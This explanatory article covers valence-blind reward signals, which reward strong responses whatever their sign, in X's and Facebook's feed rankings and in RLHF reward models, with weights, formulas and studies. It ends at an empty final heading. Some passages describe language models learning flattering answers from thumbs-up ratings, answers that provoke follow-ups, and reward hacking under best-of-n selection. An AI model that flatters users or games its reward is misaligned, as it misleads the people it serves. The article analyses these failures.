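# Valence-blind reward signals and how learned systems tell good engagement from bad

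## What intensity and valence are, and how responses become rewards

A valence-blind reward signal is a measure of success that rises when people respond strongly to something and depends little or not at all on whether the response was good or bad for them. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Suppose two people reply to the same post on a social network. One is delighted and thanks the author, and the other is furious and says so. The network's software records two replies. If the software then learns to show people more of whatever draws replies from them, both readers will get more posts of that kind, including the furious one.

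Something close to this has happened on X, formerly Twitter. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values they professed in a questionnaire. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the feed seemed to learn a great deal from those replies. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms treat both agreement and anger as a desire for more. The study was observational, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content"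 and that a later change had sharply reduced the problem.

### Two dimensions of feeling

Psychologists commonly describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated the person is, from drowsy to worked up). For reward signals, intensity means the strength of a response whatever its sign, and arousal is the felt part of it. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings around a circle, with pleasure at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. In one test of the model, 36 students sorted 28 feeling words into eight categories, and Russell used their choices to compute an angle for each word. "Delighted" was at about 25°, pleasant with some arousal. "Angry" was near 90°, slightly on the unpleasant side; 21 of the 36 students had put it in the arousal category rather than under distress or misery.

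Anger and sadness both have negative valence, but anger is more activated. Excitement is also an activated state, but its valence is positive. The distinction between activation and valence matters for rewards because platforms record actions, and people are more likely to act when they are activated.

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, tested this on newspaper articles. Their software visited the *New York Times* home page every 15 minutes for three months in 2008 and collected 6,956 articles, of which 20% reached the paper's list of most e-mailed stories. A program counted positive and negative words in each article, and human raters scored a random subset of 2,566 for how much anger, anxiety, awe or sadness each would evoke. The analysis controlled for factors including how long an article had held a prominent place on the page and how useful, interesting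 or surprising it was. An article one standard deviation above average in anger was 34% more likely to make the list. The figure was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while an article equally far above average in sadness was 16% less likely to make it.

Readers shared positive articles more than negative ones overall, but the list alone did not show whether an article had inspired awe or enraged people. Berger and Milkman then varied the emotion directly in two small laboratory experiments. In one, participants read that an airline had either smashed a band's guitars and refused to pay, or dented them and offered to help. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated their likelihood of sharing the story at 5.71 and the second at 3.37. In the other, a funnier version of a story about a sausage advertisement raised willingness to share from 2.92 to 3.97. In both experiments, participants' ratings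 of their own arousal statistically accounted for at least part of the difference.

The evidence that arousal causes sharing is weaker than these results suggest. In an earlier experiment by Berger with 40 students, even arousal unrelated to an article made people more likely to e-mail it. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* reports two larger replications, with 111 and 160 participants, that tested sharing on social media instead of by e-mail. Neither found the effect. These null results don't undermine the newspaper data, but they are evidence against the idea that physiological arousal alone makes people share.

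Negative material does not always draw more engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) finds that, across six countries, negative news posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other news posts, with no significant difference in shares. This may be partly because the "negative" category includes both sad and enraging posts. A valence-blind reward favours strong responses, and whether those are angry depends on the material and the audience.

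### Wanting, liking and three senses of "good"

Behaviour can also differ from feeling. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) separates "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on attention and action. The two depend on different brain systems. In rats, opioids and certain other chemicals doubled or tripled pleasure reactions when injected into "hotspots" about a cubic millimetre in size, whereas dopamine raised only wanting. People show the same split. In one experiment Berridge reviews, cocaine users worked for infusions too weak for them to feel. Many patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease show the reverse. They give ice cream normal pleasantness ratings, yet attach little value to pleasant things in their lives.

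Berridge distinguishes both from wanting in the ordinary sense, which is a considered desire for some outcome. An addict who has resolved to stop can still feel the pull of the drug. For most people and most things, the pull and the pleasure rise and fall together, and *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the most prominent exception. Clicks and return visits are therefore often a fair guide to enjoyment, but they are a worse guide when a product has become a habit. This last point applies findings about drugs to scrolling by analogy, which these experiments did not test.

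"Good engagement" can mean at least three things. Felt valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the response is in the moment. Endorsed value is whether the person, asked to reflect, says they want the item or answer. Welfare is whether the person's life goes better for it over weeks or longer. Suppose someone reads war news for an hour every night, and the platform records long reading times and daily visits. The reading is distressing, so its felt valence is negative. When asked, the reader says they want the coverage because citizens ought to know, so its endorsed value is positive. After three months, the reader sleeps badly and knows little more than a weekly summary would have told them, so its effect on welfare is negative.

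Both researchers and companies have noticed such gaps. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) assigns every item two hidden values, enrichment and temptation, which a recommender would have to estimate separately. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) cite this remark among their evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. A fix aimed at one sense of "good" may not address the others. For example, the reader of war news would honestly answer yes if the platform asked, "Do you want to see this?"

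### How a recommender turns responses into a score

A recommender system chooses which items to show a person and in what order. On X in 2023, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe it, the software first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user followed. A quick filter narrowed the pool. A neural network trained on past behaviour then estimated, for each remaining post, the probability that this user would like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The last step multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

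score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

The feed showed the posts with the highest scores first. When a person replied to a post, the reply became a training example from which the network learned what that person replies to. The predicted chance of another reply then raised the scores of similar posts.

The published weights in 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The following example uses invented probabilities and counts only likes and replies. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A second post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425, so it ranks above the first.

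The chance of a reply is the chance of a pleased reply plus the chance of an angry one, P(reply) = P⁺ + P⁻. The score includes only the sum of the two, so the second post, with its 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.425 whether the replies would all be thanks or all be insults. The reward is valence-blind, meaning that probability can move from P⁺ to P⁻ without changing it. A signed reward would add a term for P⁺ and subtract one for P⁻, which would require the platform to tell the two kinds of reply apart.

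A combined score can reflect valence better than its individual parts do. In the documentation of its ranking code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including a single P(reply) that does not separate replies by tone. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. A furious user therefore lowers the ranking of similar posts by blocking the author, but raises it if they only reply to argue.

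Platforms have a reason to value replies. Li and Gao class them as slow, reflective responses, unlike one-click likes, and suppose that X weighted them heavily because effort indicates quality. They have some evidence for this link. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with posts from credible sources and 33.0% of that with posts from less credible ones. Industry participants in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues thought that high-effort actions did more to keep users on a platform. But angry replies also take effort. Effort is evidence of intensity and perhaps of thought, but not of valence, so replies can indicate credible sources in one study and clashes of values in another. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026, which reduced the influence of angry and grateful replies equally.

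A company "maximises" something at several levels, and the ranking formula is the lowest. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from the launch decision, for which engineers typically run an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions on real users) for a week or two and look at clicks or views. The higher levels are team goals over six to twelve months and company goals such as the number of daily users. A company can include measures of quality at every level. If it includes them at none, it never checks whether users welcomed the extra clicks.

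### How a language model is trained on responses

A recommender picks among things that other people have made. Training a language model on human responses changes what the model itself produces. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it begins with judgements. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. They adjust it until the numbers fit the choices, commonly by the rule

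P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

People are expected to choose either answer equally often when the scores are equal, and to choose answer A about 88% of the time when its score is 2 points higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original version.

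This procedure doesn't require careful judges. Developers can train a reward model on whatever users do, such as clicking a thumbs-up, a signal OpenAI used in its 2025 update to GPT-4o. They could also train it to predict whether the user sends another message. "Thank you, and what about the second part?" and "No, that is wrong again" would then count equally as successes. The language model would learn to write answers that people follow up, and an answer that settles the matter would score badly.

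### What common signals record

Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as any action a user takes on an item, and their examples include both upvotes and downvotes. Whether engagement has a sign therefore depends on the action.

| Signal | What the system records | Sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Seconds spent on an item | None | Pleasure, study, or inability to look away |
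| Reply | That the person wrote something | None, unless the platform analyses the text | Thanks or anger |
| Like | A tap of approval | Positive | Whether the person enjoyed the item or was being polite to its author |
| Heart | A tap on a warmer symbol | Positive | Under news of a death, a heart means sympathy, not pleasure |
| Thumbs-down | A tap of disapproval | Negative | Whether the answer was wrong or only unwelcome |
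| Block | A request to see no more of an account | Negative | All milder dislike |
| Survey answer | A reply to the platform's own question | Positive or negative | The views of those who did not answer, and later effects |
| Return after a week | That the person came back | None | Satisfaction, habit, or lack of an alternative |

Dwell time shows the problem most clearly. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), which describes a recommender for short videos, compares three viewers who watch a clip to the end. One scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike, but their viewing times are identical. Only the buttons show which viewer liked the clip and which disliked it, and many viewers press neither.

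Signed signals also have gaps. Users interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) used blocking or reporting only after strong negative reactions, for instance to offensive material, so a system that relies on blocks will miss ordinary irritation. Some users pressed like to show appreciation and others to instruct the algorithm. A symbol's meaning also depends on how a company uses it. Facebook for a time gave the angry reaction five times the weight of a like, so a reaction that was clearly negative to users counted as positive in the ranking.

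A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has a sign, and in that respect it is a better signal than a further message, but it records only momentary approval. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound may reward a flattering answer at once and discover the plan's flaw six months later, when there is no rating button on the screen. Return visits cover a longer period, and *Recommendation and Temptation* mentions work that uses the probability of return as a stand-in for long-term satisfaction. But a return has no sign, because people also return out of habits they regret.

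### Related ideas

Valence-blind rewards are a kind of proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of what its designers care about. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says that recommender design usually assumes behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, but argues that behaviour in high-volume settings disproportionately reflects fast emotional reactions. Proxies can also fail in many ways that have nothing to do with valence, such as when a spammer uses fake accounts to inflate a view count.

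Economists draw a different distinction, between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. A reward built on behaviour treats an angry reply as a revealed preference for more posts like the one that provoked it. Stated preferences come closer to endorsed value, although *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* allows that users might still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflection.

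The closest term comes from recent research on recommender systems, where "sign-aware" recommendation treats dislikes, low ratings and skips as evidence against an item. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) proposes testing such systems by pairing an item that a user liked with one that the same user disliked, and measuring how often the model scores the liked one higher. A model that cannot tell them apart gets 50%. In one case that the paper plots, the scores for liked and disliked items overlapped almost entirely, and the disliked items scored slightly higher.

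## When rewarding strong responses helps users and when it harms them

Rewarding strong responses without regard to valence will still mostly serve people well if most of what provokes a strong response in them is also good for them.

Let v be the value of an item to a user, positive if the item is good for them and negative if it is bad. Here v can stand for felt valence, endorsed value or welfare, provided it keeps the same meaning throughout. A system that served its users would maximise the sum of v. In the simplest valence-blind case, a user's response has strength |v|, the size of v without its sign, and the system maximises the sum of |v| instead. Items worth +3 and −3 then earn the same reward.

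In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) analyse an "engagement learner", a recommender whose utility is the sum of the absolute values of all the ratings that users reveal through likes, comments and views. They use it to study protests in which people deliberately interact with items they believe a platform suppresses. If 1,000 users each raise their rating of such an item from 0 to 2, the platform's utility rises by 2,000, even though these users have no personal interest in the item and are acting in protest.

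Under certain conditions the protest also helps other users, because the recommender learns that a neglected minority likes the item and begins to show it to them. Fedorova and colleagues simulated this with data from the book site Goodreads, having 80% of the readers of popular books add a neglected book to their shelves. For one author, the number of interested readers who were recommended the book rose from 1 of 15 to all 15. Taking absolute values changes nothing in this model, because revealed ratings cannot be negative, but it matters once some items are bad for the people who respond to them.

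### When strong responses are mostly good

Suppose the values of the available items follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance s². The system knows only that an item drew a response of strength t, so the item is worth either +t or −t. On this curve, +t is e^(2mt/s²) times as likely as −t. Weighting the two possibilities by their likelihood gives

expected value = t · tanh(mt/s²),

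where tanh is a function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at 1 for large positive numbers and at −1 for large negative ones.

If m = 0, good and bad items are equally common at every response strength, so the expected value is always zero. Selecting for stronger responses then increases the user's delight and distress equally.

A small lean towards good items changes this a great deal. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, about 69% of items are good and the average item is worth 0.5. A response of strength 2 comes from a good item 88% of the time, and the item's expected value is about 1.5. Stronger responses are even more likely to come from good items, so a platform with this mix could ignore the sign and still do well by its users on average. If m is negative, the strongest responses are the most likely to come from bad items. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative, not estimates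 for any real feed.

### When bad items provoke more

The formula assumes that a good item and an equally bad one provoke equally strong responses, which may not be true. In the newspaper data described earlier, anger made people more likely to share an article and sadness made them less likely to, so two equally harmful articles can get different amounts of response.

Suppose that bad items draw twice as much response per unit of value as good items, again with m = 0.5 and s = 1. A response of strength 2 then comes from either a good item worth +2 or a bad item worth −1. Both values are 1.5 from the mean, so items near them are equally common. But doubling the response spreads the bad items over twice the range of strengths, so only half as many bad items as good ones produce a response near 2. The item is therefore good with probability 2/3, and its expected value is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 =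 1.0.

At strength 4, an item is worth either +4 or −2. Items worth +4 are so rare on this curve that an item worth −2 is about ten times as likely, which makes the expected value about −1.5. The expected value crosses zero at a strength of about 3.2.

A platform shows its top-ranked items, which vary in response strength. The table gives the average value of what the user sees if the platform shows only items above a certain response strength.

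| Items shown | Share of all items | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.50 |
| Response above 1 | 47% | 0.74 |
| Response above 2 | 13% | 0.50 |
| Response above 3 | 3% | −0.76 |

A loose filter improves on showing items at random, a tighter one brings no gain, and a very tight one does harm. The items and the reward are the same in every row, but tighter selection picks more extreme items, and among those, bad items outnumber good ones. Real feeds select at least this tightly. A user who reads 45 of X's roughly 1,500 candidate posts sees 3% of them.

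Language models face the same problem when a system generates several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The bell curve can produce all four patterns. With m = 0.5 and equal responses to good and bad items, average value keeps rising, but doubling the response to bad items makes it rise and then fall. With m = −0.5 and equal responses, it keeps falling, but doubling the response to good items makes it fall and then rise.

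An inaccurate reward therefore need not become harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which the measured reward is the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so harder selection does no damage. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the items or answers that get selected.

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines this for a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, the measure becomes less useful among the top-scoring options as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than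 large values of the goal, options with large errors fill the top of the ranking. Among those top options, a higher score then goes with a lower true value. For errors of this kind, the analysis suggests that even a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal becomes risky when a platform selects less than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%.

Their worst case drops the assumption of independence. If extreme errors are most common for the worst options, hard selection can push the expected value of the goal down without limit. The doubled response above is a simple version of this, because it overstates bad items more as they get worse. A good item's score equals its value, but a bad item worth −2 scores 4, an overstatement of 6.

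### Users who consume more than they want

The harms described so far come from bad items. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a feed can also fail people who value every item in it. It compares the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

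Their model splits the user, who sees one item after another, into a reflective part ("system 2") and an impulsive part ("system 1"). For the reflective part, each item is worth v̄ on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective part still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

The impulsive part reacts only to the current item. Each item hooks it with probability p, and the user then goes straight to the next item without deciding whether to continue. The reflective part can end the session only after an item that doesn't hook the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

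A session then has two phases. In the first, the user still wants content and consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, gaining v̄ − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough but continues until an item fails to hook, which takes p/(1 − p) further items on average and costs W for each. Adding up the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

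When content is more moreish, the session is longer and less valuable. The user's reflective part looks ahead, and if a session would have negative value, the user does not open the app.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to detect. Let W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.8, with no moreishness (p = 0). The average session is 5 items long and worth 10 to the user. The platform then changes its content, and the average session doubles to 10 items. If q rose to 0.9, users found more that they wanted, and a session is now worth 20. If p rose to 5/6 instead, users had more trouble stopping, and a session is now worth 5. A platform that measured only session length in its A/B tests would approve both changes.

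If the platform keeps raising moreishness, sessions reach 15 items at p = 10/11, where their net value to the user is zero. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly went "cold turkey".

Moreishness can be good for users, because gripping content is often better content. If the average value of an item in the example rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + p, the value of a session climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55. Engagement is a good guide to value up to that point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but their value falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.94.

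Whether a platform can trust engagement therefore depends on the range of content it chooses from, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to kinds of food. If the content is like salad, making it more engaging is probably still good for users, but if it is like candy, it probably isn't. They prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. When the two conflict, the most engaging content must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen without any lapse of self-control, as when a viewer deliberately watches all of a long series of instructional videos though one short video would have taught the same thing.

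The same design choice can also affect some content more than other content. Autoplay increases moreishness because it gives the reflective part fewer chances to step in. If a platform introduced autoplay and viewing rose far more for celebrity gossip than for science videos, that would suggest the gossip is more moreish, and would be a reason to give viewing time less weight when ranking gossip. A reminder to take a break has the opposite effect, because it lets people who have had enough stop and makes little difference to those who still want more.

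The paper is theoretical and does not estimate p, q or v̄ for any platform. It also treats the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones, so "value" in the model means something close to what the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an evening of idle scrolling would count fewer of the extra items as a loss. But either way, there is a gap between what people consume and what they would choose on reflection, and session length does not reveal it.

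### What it means when users stay

People usually defend engagement by appealing to revealed preference. A user who spends an hour on a feed could have spent it on something else, so the feed was presumably worth more to them. Users can also leave a platform that makes them miserable, which gives the company a reason to avoid making them miserable.

Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that, in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds consistently have substantially higher long-run retention than chronological ones, meaning that more users keep coming back. Researcher Jonathan Stray, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, also says that engagement ranking is good for retention and is not universally bad for users. Writers in Lawfare who have worked in and studied large platforms dispute the idea that companies pursue engagement at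 the expense of well-being.

In theory, giving weight to the long run can also help users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that optimising engagement can greatly reduce the value users get, but that a platform that weights the future almost as heavily as the present can achieve nearly the best possible levels of both engagement and user value. The platform does this by showing risky items, which a user may turn out to love, alongside popular ones.

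In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform aims only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats long sessions as evidence of happiness. An independent developer who re-ranked the feed using the same data would make the same mistake.

In that model, the freedom to leave ensures that the platform never makes users worse off than they would be without it, because they foresee what a session will be worth and stay away if its value is negative. Yet when only moreishness varies, the platform that maximises engagement leaves them with zero benefit. Users leave only when the platform becomes worse than their next-best option, so it can get much worse before they go. In the bell-curve example with doubled responses, average value falls to zero when the platform shows only the top 6% of items. A user whose alternative is worth zero would therefore stay with a platform that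 shows the top 13%, although random items would serve them equally well and a looser filter would serve them better.

Retention adds information that session length lacks. If a feed becomes harder to stop scrolling but less valuable, the people with the best alternatives leave first, and those who remain have longer sessions. A company that looks only at average session length sees an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also tracking how many people use the platform or how often they visit, since fewer visits alongside longer sessions points to junk-food content. Some recommenders train directly on return times.

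Habit weakens this check because it can make opening the app as impulsive as scrolling, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective part of a person makes that decision. They also leave out addiction proper, in which past consumption changes how a person feels with and without the product. People can also arrive without choosing to visit, for instance through a video a friend shared on another site.

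Retention is also weak evidence of benefit when the alternatives are poor, because people stay if the platform is better than what else is on offer. A popular platform can even make the alternatives worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used real incentives to estimate the value of TikTok and Instagram to college students. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the students benefited from both platforms. Once the researchers accounted for the harm that a popular platform does to people who don't use it, the estimated benefit became negative. Each student may sensibly stay because their friends are there, so retention would be high even if all of them would be better off without the platform. The study covered only students and valued each platform as a whole, so it does not show that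 engagement ranking caused the loss, but it does undermine the inference that people who stay are benefiting.

Delay makes it hard to learn from users' departures. If someone leaves in June because of what they saw in April, the company has to work out which of thousands of items was responsible. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes data on return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. The paper also analyses which days' behaviour precedes a lasting rise in engagement. The screening model for that analysis scored 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once the analysis controlled for how much content people had seen, several shallow engagement signals changed sign, but saving an item remained a positive signal. Even a perfect model of this kind would predict only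 whether people come back, and some harms, such as months of poor sleep, may never make them leave.

Users who do not want to leave can try to steer the feed by refusing unwanted content. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-part model to determine when this is worth the effort. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but the service can keep them listening longer by playing a favourite singer who distracts them. If calm music is worth 10 to them and the singer 8, skipping the singer means giving up 8 now in the hope of getting 10 instead of 8 later.

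If other listeners' tastes push the algorithm strongly towards the singer, Shirali finds that refusing the singer benefits only users who look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions ahead. If the singer were worth 9 instead of 8, that threshold would be 10. Less patient users always accept the singer, so the algorithm, which maximises engagement, keeps playing the singer. A button for signalling disinterest makes steering the algorithm easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the singer holds the listener twice as long as calm music does and pressing the button reduces the listener's payoff by 0.5, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.25.

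## How social media feeds turn reactions into scores

A feed can fail to distinguish positive reactions from negative ones either when it records them or when it scores them. X records a grateful reply and an angry one as the same action. Facebook recorded "love" and "angry" separately but gave them the same weight in its scoring. Facebook could therefore fix its problem by changing a weight, whereas X would first have to find out what people's replies express.

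### From candidate posts to a final order

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, follows a single request for the For You feed, X's main page of recommendations. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and others come from a search for promising posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow. That search relies partly on the viewer's recent interactions, so an angry reply can change which posts become candidates.

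A neural network named Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. It estimates how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, send it to a friend, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. It scores each post independently of the other candidates. According to X's documentation, the final score is a weighted combination of these predictions, as it was in 2023.

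The network has only one output for replies. If a viewer often argues with posts about immigration, the network can learn this habit accurately, but its reply output will show only a high probability of a reply. The other predictions may still hint at the viewer's mood, since a post that someone is likely to answer but unlikely to like is probably one they disagree with. A weighted sum can't use that hint because it adds the reply and like terms separately, so a low chance of a like never reduces what a likely reply adds to the score.

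After the sum, X makes several adjustments. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. The software may move one little-seen post by a small account towards 15th or 16th place, and it spreads out posts that resemble each other. If a post's predicted penalties outweigh its predicted rewards, the software puts its score in a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. The software keeps 50 posts, and the viewer gets 35 after final safety checks. Only the adjustment for negative totals relates to valence, and it depends on the viewer being likely to press a button such as "mute".

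### Facebook's emoji reactions

Facebook users could show whether their reaction to a post was positive or negative, but the ranking formula ignored the difference. From 2017, it counted each emoji reaction, such as "love", "wow", "sad" or "angry", as five likes. This history comes from a Washington Post investigation. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the newspaper interviewed employees and analysed internal documents, which former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

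According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the documents, Facebook gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because choosing an emoji took one more step, which the company took as a sign that the post had made a greater emotional impression. This reasoning is about the intensity of a reaction, so it applies equally to love and anger.

At least one employee, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the fivefold weight would put more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones in the feed. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

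Facebook also tried to push bad posts down by cutting their scores in half. This worked for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Cutting scores by a fixed fraction changes the ranking least where scores are most extreme, which is where a valence-blind score is likely to do the most damage.

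The Washington Post reported that Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, Facebook began weighting the emoji differently according to what they meant, setting "angry" to zero and raising "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Afterwards, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. If so, the weight on the angry emoji had been making the feed worse without increasing activity. But the published accounts give no effect sizes, and Facebook changed several weights together, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement. The company also measured what people saw, not whether they felt better or wanted the new feed.

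Setting the angry emoji's weight to zero is also a mild correction. Treating the emoji as a complaint would have meant giving it a negative weight, as X does with "not interested". A Facebook spokesperson told the Post in 2021 that the company was working to reduce the distribution of content that causes negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, which would amount to treating the emoji as a complaint. None of this applied to anger expressed in comments.

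### The weights that X has published

Twitter (now X) released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the weights given to different reactions the most important part of the release, because no major platform had published its engagement formula before. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

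Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because it changed them often, and it had already updated the public file once by the time Narayanan wrote. That may explain why *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an early analysis by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gave a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, twice the later figure.

X published new code in January 2026 but withheld the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). X added the weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's report for a Russian security news site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives matching values from the repository's configuration file, and Social Media Today's values also match after rounding. X has since changed some of the weights.

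| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, replies and quotations each had a weight of 5 and reposts had a weight of 1. A reply counted 10 times as much as a like in the formula, down from 27 times in 2023. Copying a link has the largest positive weight, but whether it reflects approval is just as uncertain as with a reply, since people send each other posts that appal them as well as ones that delight them.

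X has also added dwell time, which Twitter left out of its 2023 formula. Narayanan had approved of the omission, arguing that optimising for dwell time amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. On arithmetic alone, 30 predicted seconds add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like.

### Why the weights are not exchange rates

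After the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct them. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it.

According to the note, the negative weights are so large because the actions they apply to are rare. Reports, for example, are on average more than 1,000 times rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a typical post, the chance of a report is less than 0.01%. The like term then adds 0.05 to the score, and the report term subtracts less than 0.0234. So although the weight on reports is 468 times as large as the weight on likes, the report term is typically less than half the size of the like term.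 Rarity may also help explain why muting has a larger negative weight than blocking, even though blocking is more drastic.

An actual reply or report affects the ranking indirectly, as one more example for the network to learn from. According to Antipov, it mainly changes what X recommends to people who behave in similar ways. A negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that opens a post from a shared link and reports it together should have little effect on its score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, noting that mass reporting could still influence moderation and other systems outside the formula.

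A post's score does not translate directly into audience size. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that their reach grew by the same factor. Doubling a post's score from 0.3 to 0.6 moves it above dozens of other posts if their scores fall in that range, but does not change its rank if the next highest score is 0.7. After that, its reach depends on how the new viewers react.

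### Two posts under the August weights

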